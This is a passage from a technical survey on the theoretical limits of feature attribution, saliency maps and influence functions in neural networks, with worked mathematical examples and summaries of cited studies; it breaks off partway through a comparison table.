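These networks are also small by current standards. A more recent study, *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), tested whether explanations point to the right part of an image and found that those for larger models weren't consistently better. This is different from testing whether explanations predict how the output will change.

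### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can run the model can change the input and see what happens. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works for a clearly defined task. Suppose the user wants to know whether the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ anywhere as one input moves over a range of length $r$. Assume that the model is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance moved. A change of size $\varepsilon$ then can't appear and vanish at once. If its peak is well inside the range, the output differs from its original value over a stretch of length at least $2\varepsilon/L$. So $q$ random queries all miss it with probability at most

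$$\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{Lr}\Big)^q .$$

The test reports a change only if it finds one, so it never gives a false positive. With $L=1$, a 5% range and a 1% change in output, it finds the change more than 90% of the time using five queries. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that the same success rate takes about 20,000 queries for a watermark covering ten pixels.

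### Recourse and robustness

A rejected applicant may care more about what to change than about the slope. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) defines an attribution method as recourse sensitive if, whenever the user can make a change that would help enough, the vector of scores points towards such a change. It defines a method as robust if the scores vary continuously with $x$, so that similar people get similar advice.

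Their theorem concerns a user who can move at most a distance $r$ and whose goal depends only on the model's output before and after the move. The goal must be attainable for some outputs and not already met, and the input space must contain a straight segment longer than $r$ along which the user can move freely. Under these conditions, some continuous model has no attribution method that is both recourse sensitive and robust.

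The model $f(x)=x^2$ is enough to illustrate the idea of the proof. Suppose the user can move by at most 1 and wants to raise the output by at least $\tfrac12$. Below $x=-\tfrac14$ only a move to the left achieves this, so the score must be negative. Above $x=\tfrac14$ only a move to the right does, so the score must be positive. A continuous score must therefore be zero somewhere in between, where it does not indicate a direction even though a move either way would work.

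This argument rules out every attribution method for such a model, including gradients and counterfactual explanations, not just complete and linear methods. The conflict arises only near points where the advice has to switch direction, whereas the failures in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem can occur at any data point.

Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the problem with a website that rejects profile photos if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. For one rejected photo, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all produced flat attribution maps. Following these maps wouldn't have increased the contrast, but darkening the background would have got the photo accepted.

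Fokkema and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid the conflict between robustness and recourse. An explanation could list all the directions that help instead of choosing one. It could also use transformed inputs in which the model is linear, if such inputs exist. For users who want a particular decision, the conflict disappears if the accepted points form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted points stays inside the set. The nearest accepted point is then unique and moves continuously with $x$, so pointing to it is both robust and helpful. Linear classifiers have this property, but most others don't. Where the conflict remains, the researchers would give up robustness, because recourse is the purpose of the explanation.

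### Would smoothness restore a guarantee?

One could object to these theorems that trained networks may be far smoother than the constructed ones. This doesn't answer Fokkema and colleagues, since $x^2$ is already smooth. The objection is stronger against Bilodeau and colleagues, who accept that their theory doesn't rule out help from structure that training creates, but whether it succeeds depends on what "smooth" means.

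Limiting the slope isn't enough. With the baseline again at 0 and the point at 1, consider

$$f_{\text{up}}(t)=\tfrac12+|t-\tfrac12|,\qquad f_{\text{down}}(t)=\tfrac32-|t-\tfrac12| .$$

Neither function is ever steeper than 1, and both score zero, but their slopes at $t=1$ are $+1$ and $-1$. This is why, as Bilodeau and colleagues note, their theorem still holds under a Lipschitz condition. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, construct Lipschitz models with two inputs in which the first input alone determines the output at the point being explained, yet SHAP gives it a score of zero and gives the second a non-zero score. They also argue that such models can have as many derivatives as desired, though having derivatives doesn't limit how large they are.

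Limiting the curvature does help. Suppose the gradient never changes by more than $\beta$ times the distance moved. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the line from $X$ to $x$, and a point on that line is on average half the full distance from $x$. For a single baseline with $X_j\neq x_j$, it follows that

$$\left|\frac{\Phi_j^{\text{IG}}}{x_j-X_j}-\partial_jf(x)\right|\le\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|x-X\| .$$

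If the first term is larger in absolute value than the right-hand side, it has the same sign as the true slope. This is guaranteed for every model with that curvature bound. The guarantee applies to the slope at $x$, and the curvature bound also limits how quickly the slope changes nearby.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove a related result for a whole family of methods. They assume completeness for a fixed baseline, linearity, and zero scores for ignored inputs. For any twice continuously differentiable model, the scores then equal the gradient times the difference between input and baseline, plus a remainder. If inputs lie between 0 and 1, the length of the remainder vector is at most

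$$\frac{L_x\,p\,M}{2},$$

where $M$ is the largest curvature of the model and $L_x$ limits how much the scores can change when the model's outputs change slightly. When this bound is small, the axioms add little to what the gradient already shows.

The factor $L_x$ is an extra assumption about the method. SHAP satisfies it because its scores are weighted sums of model outputs, but Integrated Gradients does not. For example, the output of the model $\epsilon\sin((x_1-x_2)/\epsilon)$ never exceeds $\epsilon$ in absolute value, yet its Integrated Gradients scores at $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ are $1$ and $-1$ however small $\epsilon$ is. The direct bound above still applies to Integrated Gradients, but the curvature in this example is too large for the bound to be useful. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest extending their theorem to ReLU networks by smoothing out the kinks. But the curvature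 at a kink grows without limit as the smoothing shrinks, so the bound becomes useless there too.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a similar conclusion using a different definition of success. They call an explanation informative if it makes the set of models the user still considers possible less able to fit random labels. Over all differentiable functions with outputs between $-1$ and 1, the gradient at a point is never informative, because a model can match it in a tiny neighbourhood of that point and behave arbitrarily elsewhere. This remains true if the functions' slope is bounded, but the gradient can be informative if their curvature is bounded too. SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth, provided the ability to fit random labels is measured on enough points, but not for trees of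 unlimited depth. An informative explanation in this sense tells the user something about the model, but the researchers leave open how informative it must be to be useful in practice.

For Integrated Gradients on images, $\beta$ may have to be very small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values. If they average 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the image is at least 194 units away from a black baseline, and the bound above allows an error of at least $97\beta$. So $\beta$ would have to be about a hundred times smaller than the slope in question. The actual error from curvature may be smaller than this worst case, but that would need measuring.

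### What is known about trained networks

Recent work provides part of what such a guarantee needs. According to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), most modern architectures use smooth activation functions, so their gradients are at least continuous. But the paper uses its slope and curvature constants only for analysis and doesn't compute them, because exact values are intractable for deep networks.

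The available estimates aren't much help either. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the simplest upper bound on a network's slope, the product of its layers' bounds, as very loose. Sampling gradients at many points gives a more accurate estimate, but it is a lower bound, and a guarantee needs an upper bound. How training changes these constants is also an open problem, according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). Günther and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2023 that built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, but none of this work shows that large networks have low curvature after ordinary training.

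Trained networks may have other useful structure. *ProxySPEX* (2025) relies on evidence that the outputs of language models depend on relatively few interactions, each between a small number of inputs. Estimating the effect of removing several words from a prompt therefore takes less computation. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues still applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients, because the models constructed in its proof need only one input and have no interactions.

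Another option is to give up the axioms. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, is neither complete nor linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Adding the same number to all its scores changes nothing the method computes, so the scores only rank components against each other. Being outside the theorem's scope doesn't guarantee that this ranking predicts behaviour.

A guarantee could also come from a certificate for one explanation instead of an assumption about the whole network. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient becomes informative, even over all differentiable functions with bounded slope, if accompanied by a proof that it changes slowly within a stated distance of $x$. Computing such a proof for a large network is still hard. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) offer a sampling-based certificate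 that takes less computation and works with any attribution method, and they test it on vision and language tasks. It shows with high probability that an explanation is stable, which is a weaker claim than a bound on the model's curvature.

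## What do gradient maps highlight in very wide networks?

A gradient map, or saliency map, plots the gradient of a class score, such as the score for "cat", over the pixels of a photograph. People usually read it as showing where in the photograph the network found its evidence. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to the gradient. In very wide networks, researchers can calculate what the map contains and compare it with the usual reading.

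Gradient maps of ordinary image classifiers look noisy. Two methods, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, produce much cleaner pictures by changing the gradient computation.

### Three rules for one step

Software computes a gradient by working backward from the output to the input, one layer at a time. At each ReLU it has two numbers: the value $t$ that entered the ReLU when the network processed the image, and the gradient $R$ arriving from the layers above. It passes $R$ on if a condition holds, and otherwise passes on zero.

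| Method | Condition for passing $R$ on |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $t>0$ |
| DeconvNet | $R>0$ |
| Guided backpropagation | $t>0$ and $R>0$ |

The condition $t>0$ comes from the derivative of the ReLU, which is 1 above zero and 0 below. The condition $R>0$, known as the backward ReLU, discards every signal that would lower the class score, so the result is no longer the network's gradient.

### Why the clean pictures look like the input

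*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) derives what each rule produces in a convolutional network with random weights. The network applies the same $m$ small filters to every patch of the image, passes the results through a ReLU, and computes each class score as a weighted sum of the outputs. All weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $c$.

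Take one patch $y$ containing $q$ numbers. Let $w_i$ be the weights of filter $i$, and let $v_i$ be the weight from that filter, at that patch, to the class score. The patch's part of the map is then

$$\sum_i v_i\,\mathbf 1[w_i^\top y>0]\,w_i,\qquad \sum_i \max(v_i,0)\,w_i,\qquad \sum_i \max(v_i,0)\,\mathbf 1[w_i^\top y>0]\,w_i$$

for the plain gradient, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation respectively. The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

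Because $v_i$ and $w_i$ are independent, the average of each term is a product of two averages. For the plain gradient, the average of $v_i$ is zero. For DeconvNet, the average of $w_i$ is zero. Both sums therefore contain only random fluctuations. In guided backpropagation neither average vanishes. The average of $\max(v_i,0)$ is $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, and the filters that respond to the patch all point to the same side as $y$, so their average points along $y$. Dividing the sum by $m$ gives, for large $m$,

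$$\frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|} .$$

Each patch of the map is a rescaled copy of the corresponding patch of the photograph. If the patches have similar norms, the map is an approximate copy of the whole image. The map does not depend on the class, because the class affects it only through $v_i$, and the average of $\max(v_i,0)$ is the same for every class.

The theorem holds for any fixed image and class, for typical random weights and enough filters. By the same calculation, with $m$ filters and $q$ numbers in a patch, the ratio of the copy of the image to the random part within that patch is about $\sqrt{m/q}/\pi$, so the copy dominates once there are roughly ten filters for every number in the patch. In a fully connected layer, the patch is the whole photograph, with about 150,000 numbers, so 4,096 neurons give a ratio of only 0.05. Nie and colleagues saw pure noise in that case. With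 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, helped by overlapping patches that average out some of the noise.

The noisy plain gradient is the accurate map for a random network, because the network has learned nothing about cats and its output depends on the pixels in a random way.

DeconvNet behaves like guided backpropagation if the network also has max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. During the backward pass, the gradient reaches only the neurons that had those largest values. Most of them had $t>0$, so pooling has roughly the same effect as the missing condition. When the researchers added a pooling layer to the random network, DeconvNet produced a picture instead of noise.

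After training, the weights are no longer independent random draws, so the calculation no longer holds, but the same behavior appears in experiments. In a trained VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 photographs. The plain gradient map changed much more between classes than the other two did. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby". The plain gradient map changed greatly, while the other two hardly changed.

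They argue that trained filters respond mainly to edges and object parts, so the modified methods recover only those parts of the image. This argument is weaker than the theorem, partly because they infer that different neurons in a later layer have nearly the same map from the fact that their incoming weights have similar histograms. Neurons can have similar weight histograms even when their individual weights differ. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extended the recovery theorem to random weights with no preferred direction, Gaussian or not. They found that a trained VGG-16 violates this condition and that its maps resemble the input less closely than those of a VGG-16 with random weights.

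### How class information fades with depth

A different argument applies to several other methods, including Deep Taylor Decomposition and a common version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). These methods pass back only positive contributions, which amounts to multiplying by a matrix with no negative entries at each layer.

Suppose that every layer multiplies by

$$A=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

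and that the explanations of two classes start as $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. After one layer they are $(0.67,0.33)$ and $(0.33,0.67)$. After three they are $(0.52,0.48)$ and $(0.48,0.52)$, and after ten they agree to four decimal places. A matrix with negative entries needn't do this. A rotation, for example, keeps the two explanations at right angles forever.

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) proved a general version. If an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices approaches a limit with no zero column and no two columns at right angles, the product of the matrices converges to a rank-one matrix, which sends every vector to the same line. The choice of class can then change the size or sign of the map but not its pattern.

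Real networks have finitely many layers, so the researchers measured how far the collapse goes. They started the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and recorded the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way. In VGG-16 and the 50-layer ResNet-50, the similarity reached at least 0.99 for most of the modified methods. For a photograph containing both a cat and a dog, LRP's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, because the backward ReLU isn't a fixed matrix, but that method's maps also collapsed in the measurements.

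Zheng and colleagues dispute that this collapse explains why the maps change little when the later layers are changed. Replacing the later layers' weights with random ones left the maps similar to the image, but setting most of those weights to zero did not, although neither change should affect the maps if the product is rank-one. The objection is convincing for guided backpropagation but less so for LRP, because setting most weights to zero can produce the zero or perpendicular columns that the theorem excludes.

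### Feature leakage

The plain gradient avoids both problems and does respond to the class. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, showed that it can still point to the wrong part of the input. Their theorem concerns inputs made of $2B$ blocks, of which the first $B$ are relevant to the task. Each example has a label $y=\pm1$, and its signal sits in a single block $J$, chosen at random from the first $B$:

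$$x_J=y\,u+\eta g_J,\qquad x_j=\eta g_j\ \text{ for } j\neq J .$$

Here $u$ is a fixed vector of length 1, the $g_j$ are random vectors of length at most 1, and $\eta$ sets the noise level. The last $B$ blocks never contain signal. The setting resembles photographs in which the object can appear in several places but never in the corners.

The network has one hidden layer in the mean-field regime, with $\nu$ as the distribution over neurons:

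$$f(x)=\int a\,\max(0,\,r^\top x+b)\;d\nu(a,r,b).$$

Chizat and Bach proved earlier that if training such a network on the logistic loss converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier. This is a distribution over neurons, each with a weight vector $(a,r,b)$ of length 1, that maximizes the smallest value of $y f(x)$ over all examples.

Shah and colleagues prove that if $\eta<1/(20B)$, there exists a max-margin classifier whose loss gradient, on every example, has the same non-zero norm on each of the $B$ relevant blocks and is exactly zero on the $B$ noise blocks. The gradient map correctly rules out the noise blocks but doesn't show which relevant block holds the signal. The researchers call this feature leakage, meaning that the map for one example also highlights places where the signal appears in other examples.

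### Ten coordinates

The smallest interesting case has ten blocks of one number each and no noise. An example is all zeros except for a single $+1$ or $-1$ in one of the first five positions, and that number is the label. Let $S=x_1+\dots+x_5$. The max-margin classifier in the proof consists of two kinds of neuron in equal shares, which together compute

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{24}}\Big[\max(0,1+S)-\max(0,1-S)\Big].$$

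For $S$ between $-1$ and $1$ this is simply $S/\sqrt{24}$. Every example has $S=\pm1$, so the margin is $1/\sqrt{24}\approx0.20$. If the signal is in position 3, the gradient is still equal on positions 1 to 5 and zero on positions 6 to 10. (The examples lie exactly at a kink, where the slope halves on one side, but the five values stay equal.)

The theorem proves only that some max-margin classifier leaks, and it assumes that training converges. In this noise-free case, though, there is no other max-margin classifier. Averaged over the ten possible examples, a single neuron of length 1 achieves a margin of at most $1/\sqrt{24}$, and only the two neurons above reach it. Any classifier whose worst margin is $1/\sqrt{24}$ must therefore be built from those two, in equal shares so that it does equally well on both labels. Convergence is then the only remaining assumption. When Shah and colleagues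 trained networks with 10,000 hidden neurons on this data, the gradients did put equal weight on all five positions.

The gradient describes the model correctly, since raising $x_1$ would raise the output even when the signal is in position 3. The map is misleading only if it is read as showing where the evidence was in this example. Multiplying the gradient by the input, or using Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline, would locate the evidence here because the other positions contain zeros. This remedy doesn't carry over to photographs, which are rarely blank away from the object.

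### Leakage in trained networks

To test the idea on images, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST. Each image stacks two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains an uninformative square pattern. Trained networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the uninformative block almost never changed their predictions. Yet the gradient maps of both a simple fully connected network and an 18-layer ResNet highlighted both blocks.

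The researchers then trained networks on a version with the digit fixed at the top of every image, and the maps highlighted only the digit. The square pattern was still there, so its presence alone can't explain the earlier maps. The changing position of the digit probably does. On the original version, Integrated Gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and a method that covers up patches of the image also leaked.

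Ordinary photographs don't come with a known answer about which pixels matter, so the researchers used a retraining test called DiffROAR. It ranks each image's pixels by the size of the gradient, keeps a chosen share from the top of the ranking and blanks the rest. One new network trains on these images, and another trains on images that keep the same share from the bottom. The DiffROAR score is the first network's accuracy minus the second's. A useful ranking should score above zero, and a random ranking scores zero on average.

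For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained on ten groups of ImageNet photographs, the score was negative whenever the share was below about 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. But for a fully connected network trained on photographs of house numbers, the score was above zero at every share, and for one trained on pictures of clothing, the gradient ranking did about as well as a random one.

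Shah and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the test, which is that the retrained network may rely on different evidence from the original. The blanks could also reveal the answer, since a monkey-shaped hole still shows a monkey. BlockMNIST is stronger evidence for leakage, although its images are far simpler than real photographs.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes each training image, within a small limit, in whatever way most increases the network's error, and trains the network to classify the changed image correctly. Shah and colleagues found that this training greatly improved the gradient maps. On BlockMNIST, the gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of pixels kept, three more architectures had DiffROAR scores of about $-5$, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training, and about 15 after adversarial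 training.

The ten-coordinate example suggests why. If an adversary can shift every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, it can lower $S$ from 1 to $1-5\varepsilon$, so the leaking classifier fails once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.2. A classifier that ignores small values holds out longer:

$$\sum_{i=1}^5\Big[\max(0,2x_i-1)-\max(0,-2x_i-1)\Big].$$

It stays correct for every $\varepsilon$ below 0.5, and its gradient on a clean example is non-zero only at the signal. Networks that Shah and colleagues trained against shifts of 0.35 had gradients like this.

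They did not prove that adversarial training leads to this classifier, but they conjectured that a similar one, which ignores values up to one third, has the largest margin for shifts close to 0.5. That threshold is too low for five relevant coordinates, because four shifts of more than 0.4 can together outweigh the signal. Raising it to one half, as above, fixes the error and keeps the clean gradient on the signal alone.

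Lunk, Garreau and colleagues have since proved a related result for networks with one hidden layer in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026). They study a training objective that closely resembles adversarial training and coincides with it for one loss. As the number of examples $n$ and the width $m$ grow and $\varepsilon$ shrinks slowly enough (for example, $m=n$ and $\varepsilon=n^{-1/3}$), some subsequence of the best networks converges with probability one to a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, this one minimises the average sum of the gradient's absolute values plus a complexity penalty.

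A penalty on that sum favours gradients concentrated on few pixels. In the ten-coordinate example, the function $S$ has a gradient of 1 at five positions, for a total of 5, while the thresholded classifier has a gradient of 2 at one position. Both output $\pm1$ on clean examples. The theorem doesn't cover this dataset because it requires data spread over the whole input space. It also assumes that training comes very close to the best possible network.

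### Larger image classifiers

On ImageNet, Lunk and colleagues found the predicted pattern in a ResNet-50. Its maps were noisy after ordinary training and sparse after adversarial training, even with a small limit on the perturbations. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured sparsity on a scale where higher values mean more concentrated maps. Adversarial training raised sparsity from 0.49 to 0.68 for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette. The maps also became slightly less stable relative to changes in the network's output, so a sparse map can still be unreliable.

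Blurring one of the network's internal layers during adversarial training recovered some of that stability. The 65 participants in a study also rated the resulting maps as more trustworthy. Such ratings are weak evidence that a map is correct, since guided backpropagation produces convincing images even in a random network.

Too much robustness may also be harmful. Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, argue that maps look meaningful when a model is less sensitive to unrealistic changes to an image than to realistic ones. They identify a range of excessive robustness, above the level that suits the data, that affects both the maps and the model's accuracy.

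It is also unclear how reliably adversarial training removes leakage. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) repeated the BlockMNIST experiment with Integrated Gradients and found leakage in adversarially trained networks too, whereas Shah and colleagues had found none in these with the same method.

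## When do influence functions correctly trace predictions to training data?

Training-data attribution traces a prediction to the examples the network learned from, whereas gradient maps trace it to parts of the input. The aim is to determine how the prediction would have changed if the network had been trained without one of those examples. Leave-one-out retraining measures this directly by removing the example, training again and comparing the two predictions. Doing this for all $n$ examples takes $n$ extra training runs, so researchers usually estimate the change with an influence function. Statisticians developed influence functions for simpler models, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

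### A first-order estimate

Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on example $i$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that minimise the total loss. Now reduce the importance of example $i$ from 1 to $1-\varepsilon$. The minimum moves, and the influence function is the rate at which it starts to move:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta),\qquad H=\sum_j\nabla^2\ell_j(\hat\theta).$$

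The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, measures how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. Removing the example completely means setting $\varepsilon=1$, so the estimate assumes that the minimum keeps moving at its initial rate as $\varepsilon$ goes from 0 to 1. Multiplying the estimated change in the weights by the gradient of a prediction gives the estimated change in that prediction.

In least-squares regression, the exact answer is available for comparison. Removing example $i$ also removes its contribution to the curvature, which the influence function ignores. The size of that contribution is the example's leverage, $h_i=x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$, and a standard matrix identity gives

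$$\text{influence estimate}=(1-h_i)\times\text{true change}.$$

This holds for every prediction, including the one for example $i$ itself. The estimate is 10% too small when $h_i=0.1$ and 90% too small when $h_i=0.9$.

Both cases occur when fitting a line $y=\theta x$ to two examples, $(3,6)$ and $(1,1)$. The best slope is 1.9, and the leverages are 0.9 and 0.1. Removing the first example lowers the slope to 1, a change of $-0.9$, but the influence function predicts $-0.09$. Removing the second raises the slope to 2, a change of $+0.1$, and the influence function predicts $+0.09$. The two examples get scores of equal size, although removing the first changes the slope nine times as much as removing the second.

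If there is no regularization and the data determine the weights uniquely, the leverages add up to the number of weights $p$. The average leverage over the $n$ training examples is then $p/n$, so influence functions work well when there are many more examples than weights.

Dividing each estimate by $1-h_i$ corrects the error exactly in least squares. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, applied the same correction to logistic regression, where it is only approximate because the curvature depends on the weights. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data from image, text and audio tasks. The uncorrected estimates were typically too small, while the corrected ones closely matched the results of retraining. On a task with 1,800 examples with 2,048 inputs each, the uncorrected estimates became accurate only under strong regularization.

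In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) prove error rates for logistic regression with Gaussian inputs and $p$ far below $\sqrt n$. When one randomly chosen example is removed, the average error in the weights is about $p^{3/2}/n^2$ for the influence function and $p/n^2$ for the corrected version, ignoring logarithmic factors, with high probability over the training data. The removal itself moves the weights by about $\sqrt p/n$, so the influence function's relative error is about $p/n$, the same as the average leverage in least squares.

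### Influence in very wide networks

The effect of removing a training example also has an exact formula in the kernel regime, even when the network has more weights than training examples, as large networks often do. In this regime, training barely changes the hidden features, so the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features.

Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, analyse a network with one hidden ReLU layer of width $m$. They train only the first layer, using squared error plus a penalty of $\lambda/2$ times the squared distance from the starting weights. Let $K$ be the matrix of neural tangent kernel values between training examples, $K_x$ the vector of values between a test input $x$ and each training example, and $Y$ the vector of labels. With $G=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$, the kernel prediction is $f(x)=K_x^\top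 GY$. Removing example $i$ changes it by

$$f_{-i}(x)-f(x)=-\alpha_i(x)\,\big(y_i-f_{-i}(x_i)\big),\qquad \alpha_i(x)=(GK_x)_i .$$

The factor $\alpha_i(x)$ is the weight that the prediction at $x$ puts on label $y_i$. The other factor is the error the model would make on example $i$ if trained without it. That error equals $(GY)_i/G_{ii}$, so a single matrix inversion gives the effect of removing each example.

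Zhang and Zhang prove that a wide network's true leave-one-out effect approaches this formula. Fix a training example and a test input, both of length 1, and suppose that $0<\lambda<\sqrt n$ and that the predictions are bounded. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random starting weights, the effect on the test loss then differs from the kernel value by at most a constant times $\epsilon$, provided that

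$$m\ \ge\ C\,\frac{n^8}{\kappa^2\epsilon^2\delta^4\lambda^6}$$

for some constant $C$. The standard deviation $\kappa$ of the starting weights must itself be at most about $\sqrt\delta\,\lambda\epsilon/n$. Substituting this value makes the required width grow as $n^{10}$, which for 5,000 examples is about $10^{37}$ before counting the other factors.

Zhang and Zhang trained networks on 5,000 images to distinguish handwritten sevens from nines, or cars from planes, and compared the formula's predictions with the results of actual retraining. As the width rose from 10,000 to 80,000, the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.93 to 0.97 for digits and from 0.86 to 0.96 for cars and planes. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Agreement therefore improved with width, as the theorem predicts, but at least for these two tasks, the necessary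 width was far smaller than the theorem states.

### Regularization and unusual examples

This guarantee is for the exact kernel formula. The ordinary influence function still has the leverage problem, because it replaces the error $y_i-f_{-i}(x_i)$ with the smaller error $y_i-f(x_i)$ that the model makes after training on the example. The smaller error is again $1-h_i$ times the larger one, with $h_i=1-\lambda G_{ii}$. With very weak regularization, a wide network fits its training labels almost perfectly, so the estimates shrink toward zero even when removing an example would change the prediction substantially.

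If $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K$, every example satisfies

$$h_i\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\min}+\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda=\lambda_{\min}$, for example, influence functions underestimate every change in a prediction by at least 50%. Zhang and Zhang prove a similar bound for changes in the test loss, with an extra term that is usually small. In their experiments, the average error followed the bound as $\lambda$ varied from $1/16$ to 16.

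The error also depends on how many similar examples the training set contains. Suppose an example appears $c$ times and is at right angles to all the other examples. For this network's kernel, its leverage is $1/(c+2\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.05$, the estimate is about 91% too small for an example with no duplicates and 10% too small for one of ten copies. Zhang and Zhang prove more generally that, for clustered data, the error bound falls as a cluster's share of the data grows. The proof requires strong regularization, but they observed the same pattern with weak regularization. Influence functions are therefore least reliable for unusual examples, whose removal often affects predictions most.

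### What changes in ordinary training

The kernel formula assumes that removing an example leaves $K$ unchanged for the remaining ones. If the hidden features move during training, removing an example can change which features the network learns, and the formula doesn't account for this. The Hessian-based influence function uses the curvature of the loss at the trained network, so it doesn't require fixed features, but it requires the network to be at a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually violate this condition. Their loss often has flat or downward-curving directions, and training rarely continues until it reaches a minimum.

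A calculation in one direction illustrates the effect of stopping early. Let the curvature be $c$ and the step size $\eta$, and suppose that example $i$'s gradient $g$ stays roughly constant. If its importance is slightly lower throughout training, the weights respond after $t$ steps at the rate

$$\frac gc\Big[1-(1-\eta c)^t\Big].$$

The influence function gives the final value, $g/c$. With $\eta c=0.001$, the response after 500 steps is only 39% of that, so the influence function is about two and a half times too large. The usual remedy, damping, adds a constant to the curvature in every direction, which reduces the contribution of nearly flat directions. But according to Sindlinger and colleagues, earlier work shows that such fixes move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues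 (2025) found that dropping the flatter directions and keeping only those with high curvature made the estimates much less accurate.

In the kernel regime, early stopping is less of a problem because a formula gives the prediction at every moment of training. Zhang and Zhang used this formula to track how influence changed during training on a dataset with 40% of the labels flipped. At first, the most influential images for most test inputs were correctly labelled. Mislabelled images then became dominant, before their influence declined.

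Ordinary networks can also reach different end points depending on the random starting weights or the order of the data, and this variation can hide the effect of one example. Suppose that removing an example changes a test loss by 0.001 on average, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. After 800 runs with the example and 800 without it, the standard error of the difference would still be as large as the effect. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue for this reason that leave-one-out comparisons are "not broken, just noisy".

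They also prove that influence functions don't need a unique minimum. Their theorem differentiates through stochastic gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training procedure, to find how the weights change with an example's importance. For almost every run that ends at a local minimum, this derivative converges to the influence function there, plus a possible component along exactly flat directions. The theorem assumes suitably shrinking step sizes, bounded weights, fast enough convergence near the minima, and an example whose gradient has no component along the flat directions. On a small regression task, the two calculations reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. But the theorem covers only a tiny change in an example's importance, so the leverage error from removing the example completely remains.

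### Comparisons with retraining

Recent tests compare influence scores with several kinds of retraining. Wang and colleagues retrained on random halves of the data and averaged over many random starts, so they tested predictions about a typical new network. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, kept the starting weights and data order fixed and asked how one particular run would have changed. Their method computes the exact derivative through every training step. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, applied it to language models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested the narrower question of what happens if one example is missing from a single update.

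| Study | Network | Data removed | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Small networks and a fine-tuned GPT-2 | Random half | About 0.5 in many settings, often 0.6 when averaged over several models |
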